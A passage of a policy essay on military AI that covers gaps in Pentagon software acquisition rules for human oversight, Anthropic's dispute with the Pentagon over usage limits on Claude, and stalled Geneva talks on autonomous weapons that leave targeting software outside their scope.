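The April 2026 targeting doctrine includes new material on reducing civilian harm, which the Joint Staff called one of the key updates. But when Central Command went to war that February, it had only one person working on reducing civilian harm.

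### Where human oversight drops out of a purchase

Officials could deal with many of these problems earlier, when they decide what software to buy. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's standard process for buying software. In the planning phase, a programme office writes documents that include a test strategy, a cybersecurity strategy and a support plan. In the execution phase, developers deliver the software in short cycles and improve it based on user feedback.

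Lugo and Davis, both at Purdue University, invented two purchases, one of an AI system and one of conventional software, and traced them through the planning phase. At each step they noted whether the rules gave a programme office explicit help, partial help or none. The rules worked well for cybersecurity and for dividing a project into parts. They gave little or no help with training data quality, tracing which version of a model produced a result, or deciding when to retrain a model whose accuracy has fallen.

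Guidance on human oversight is in supplementary documents outside the core process. An officer buying software to label vehicles has to write a cybersecurity strategy, but no fixed step requires the officer to decide how many minutes a reviewer will have for each label or what the reviewer will see besides the label. An office may look up the guidance and add those requirements, but if it is in a hurry it can leave them out and still complete its paperwork.

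This was an exercise on paper, so it can't show how often real offices leave such requirements out, but two answers to GAO's survey suggest that the difficulty is real. The Marine Corps reported that the Responsible AI tools were not available on its classified systems, where much targeting work takes place, which makes the guidance hard for programme offices to follow. The Air Force reported that it had too little information about the data and algorithms in suppliers' proprietary models, which makes those models hard to check.

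Lugo and Davis propose an AI branch of the existing pathway and changes to the documents that offices already write. Their proposal should appeal even to officials who want to buy quickly, because adding a missing requirement to a plan is much cheaper than adding it to a finished system.

### The dispute with Anthropic

A supplier can forbid by contract uses of AI that government rules do not prohibit, as Anthropic tried to do with Claude. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI had each signed a deal with the Pentagon in July 2025. Early in 2026, after the military had reportedly used Claude in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, Anthropic asked the Pentagon to promise not to use Claude in weapons that identify and fire on targets without human input. It also asked the Pentagon to promise not to use Claude to spy on Americans, particularly by analysing location and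 financial records that the military buys from commercial sellers.

The Pentagon refused. Hegseth's strategy calls for contracts that allow "any lawful use", and GAO notes that he redefined Responsible AI to include freedom from suppliers' usage policies. The department then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and excluded it from defence contracts. Under American law, that label is mainly for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage or spy on military systems.

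The Pentagon has a serious argument for its position. Elected officials, unlike a company's managers, answer for the use of force, and no army would let a missile manufacturer approve its targets. "Fully autonomous weapon" has no settled meaning, so a supplier and a commander might disagree in the middle of a war about whether a ban on such weapons covers software that shoots down incoming drones. A commander can't rely on a tool that a company might withdraw over such a disagreement.

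Anthropic's case rests on how few uses the word "lawful" excludes. American policy allows autonomous weapons after a review, and the military can buy Americans' location data without a judge's approval. Both of the company's limits therefore concerned things the government may legally do. A developer also knows better than its customers where a model tends to fail, and buyers can use a language model, unlike a missile, for tasks nobody discussed at the time of sale. Congress could settle the surveillance question by passing the proposed Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would stop agencies from buying certain sensitive data about Americans without legal process.

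If the Pentagon's AI doesn't select or strike targets on its own, as a Pentagon official said in June, the limit on weapons would not have restricted anything the department was doing at the time. The department was defending its freedom to change course later. Anthropic was asking for less protection than the publicity might suggest. In Maven, Claude helped to suggest and rank targets while people ordered the strikes. Anthropic's limit on weapons allowed this, and its terms would not have prevented the strike on Minab.

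Neither argument explains the supply-chain label very well. The Pentagon could have declined Anthropic's terms and bought from a competitor, as any customer may. The label also fits poorly with the Pentagon's own conduct, since American forces kept using Claude in the war with Iran. A defender of the label could say that software can't be removed from a working system overnight, and that a supplier who may restrict a tool in wartime poses a different kind of risk. That would be a good reason to find a second supplier, but a weaker reason to treat Anthropic like a channel for sabotage.

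Anthropic challenged the designation in court, arguing that it violated due process and the company's right to free speech. On 13 October 2026 it asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear the case, according to Bot Mutiny. Companies normally make that request after losing before a three-judge panel. A victory for Anthropic would decide only how the government may treat a supplier, and the Pentagon could still buy a model without those limits.

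### Two more years in Geneva

International rules would bind governments regardless of what their suppliers agreed to. Since 2013, states have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had set the end of 2026 as the deadline for a binding agreement. The treaty's review conference that November was the main chance to start negotiating a new protocol before then.

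A group of government experts had already agreed on elements of a possible text, but not on whether it would be legally binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted states to draft binding rules within a year. More than 95 countries expressed support for a treaty during the conference, according to Stop Killer Robots. In October, 163 countries in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call for negotiations.

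The convention works by consensus, however, so one government can block all the others. Anews reports that the United States and Russia opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Mother Jones also lists Israel as an opponent. The conference gave the experts two more years to work on a text about how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons. In 2028 they are to recommend whether it should become a binding protocol.

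Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" that keeps a treaty possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and warned that the risks had grown throughout 2026. Nakamitsu is right that the outcome is better than the talks collapsing. But before the conference met, Russia was apparently testing drones that choose their own targets. By 2028 such drones may be ordinary equipment that armies will be reluctant to give up.

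The Red Cross argues that if the person launching an autonomous weapon can't predict what it will strike, or when and where, that person can't judge whether civilians will be present or whether the harm to them would be excessive. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and limits on others so that they attack only military objectives.

The United States has argued in earlier rounds that the existing law of war is enough, and that autonomy can protect civilians by making attacks more precise. Russia has also called existing law sufficient, and new rules premature. Israel, which makes the Harpy and depends on automatic defences against rockets, has also stressed possible humanitarian benefits and preferred to judge weapons case by case. France takes a middle position, proposing with Germany and others that states renounce weapons that operate completely outside human control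 and regulate the rest.

Autonomous weapons already fall under the law of war, as opponents of a treaty say, but that law has no test that anyone could apply to a particular launch. It requires "feasible" precautions, and two honest officers could disagree about what was feasible. A protocol might instead require that a drone searching for targets stay within a stated area, switch itself off after 30 minutes and keep a record of its target categories. An investigator could check those things from a recovered drone, as Ukrainian investigators reportedly did in Zaporizhzhia.

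A fixed limit of thirty minutes could be far too long over a town and needlessly short in mid-ocean. Cheating would also be easy, since a drone that follows a marked truck may look exactly like one that picks its own target, and a programmer can change one into the other. France's proposal to ban weapons "completely" outside human control might prohibit nothing that an army wants, because a human chooses where to launch almost every weapon.

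Supporters of a treaty could leave the convention and negotiate through the General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. Stop Killer Robots has named the Assembly as an alternative. In the 1990s, a group of governments took a similar route to ban anti-personnel mines. The ban led most countries to give up the mines, though the United States, Russia and China never joined. It has held up less well near a war, since Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left it after Russia invaded Ukraine. A treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure, and countries whose armies face the heaviest jamming would have the strongest reasons to stay out.

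### Why Geneva left out targeting software

Even a strong protocol would probably not have applied to Maven, the Gospel or Lavender. The talks concern only autonomous weapons, and targeting software falls outside them because a person still gives the order, however briefly that person looks at the file. The convention itself covers particular kinds of weapon, and a program that ranks buildings is a tool for staff work rather than a weapon.

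There are practical reasons to keep military planning software out of treaty talks. The same program may plan fuel deliveries and propose targets, so negotiators would struggle to define what they were regulating. Governments would also have to discuss their intelligence methods, which they guard even more closely than their weapons. The talks require consensus, so adding the subject could well have ended them.

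A treaty that left out targeting software would have a serious gap, because the software has affected far more attacks than autonomous drones have. Mother Jones reports that Israel's military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets in real time between October 2023 and the end of 2025. Confirmed and alleged deaths from drones that chose their own targets number fewer than ten. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons could also encourage armies to keep a person in the process only to press a button, since that would be enough to avoid the rules.

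Negotiators could regulate how people review proposed targets instead of regulating the software. They might require that a person see the evidence for each target and the date of that evidence, have the authority to reject the target, and record how long the review took. These rules would apply whether a computer or a clerk had drawn up the target list, so states would not have to agree on a definition of AI. An army could falsify the records, but it would have to do so for every strike.

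Governments have discussed targeting software mainly in voluntary forums. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration that covers all military AI, including decision-support systems. Its signatories agree to train the people who use or approve these systems to understand their limits and resist automation bias. The declaration isn't legally binding and doesn't provide for inspections.
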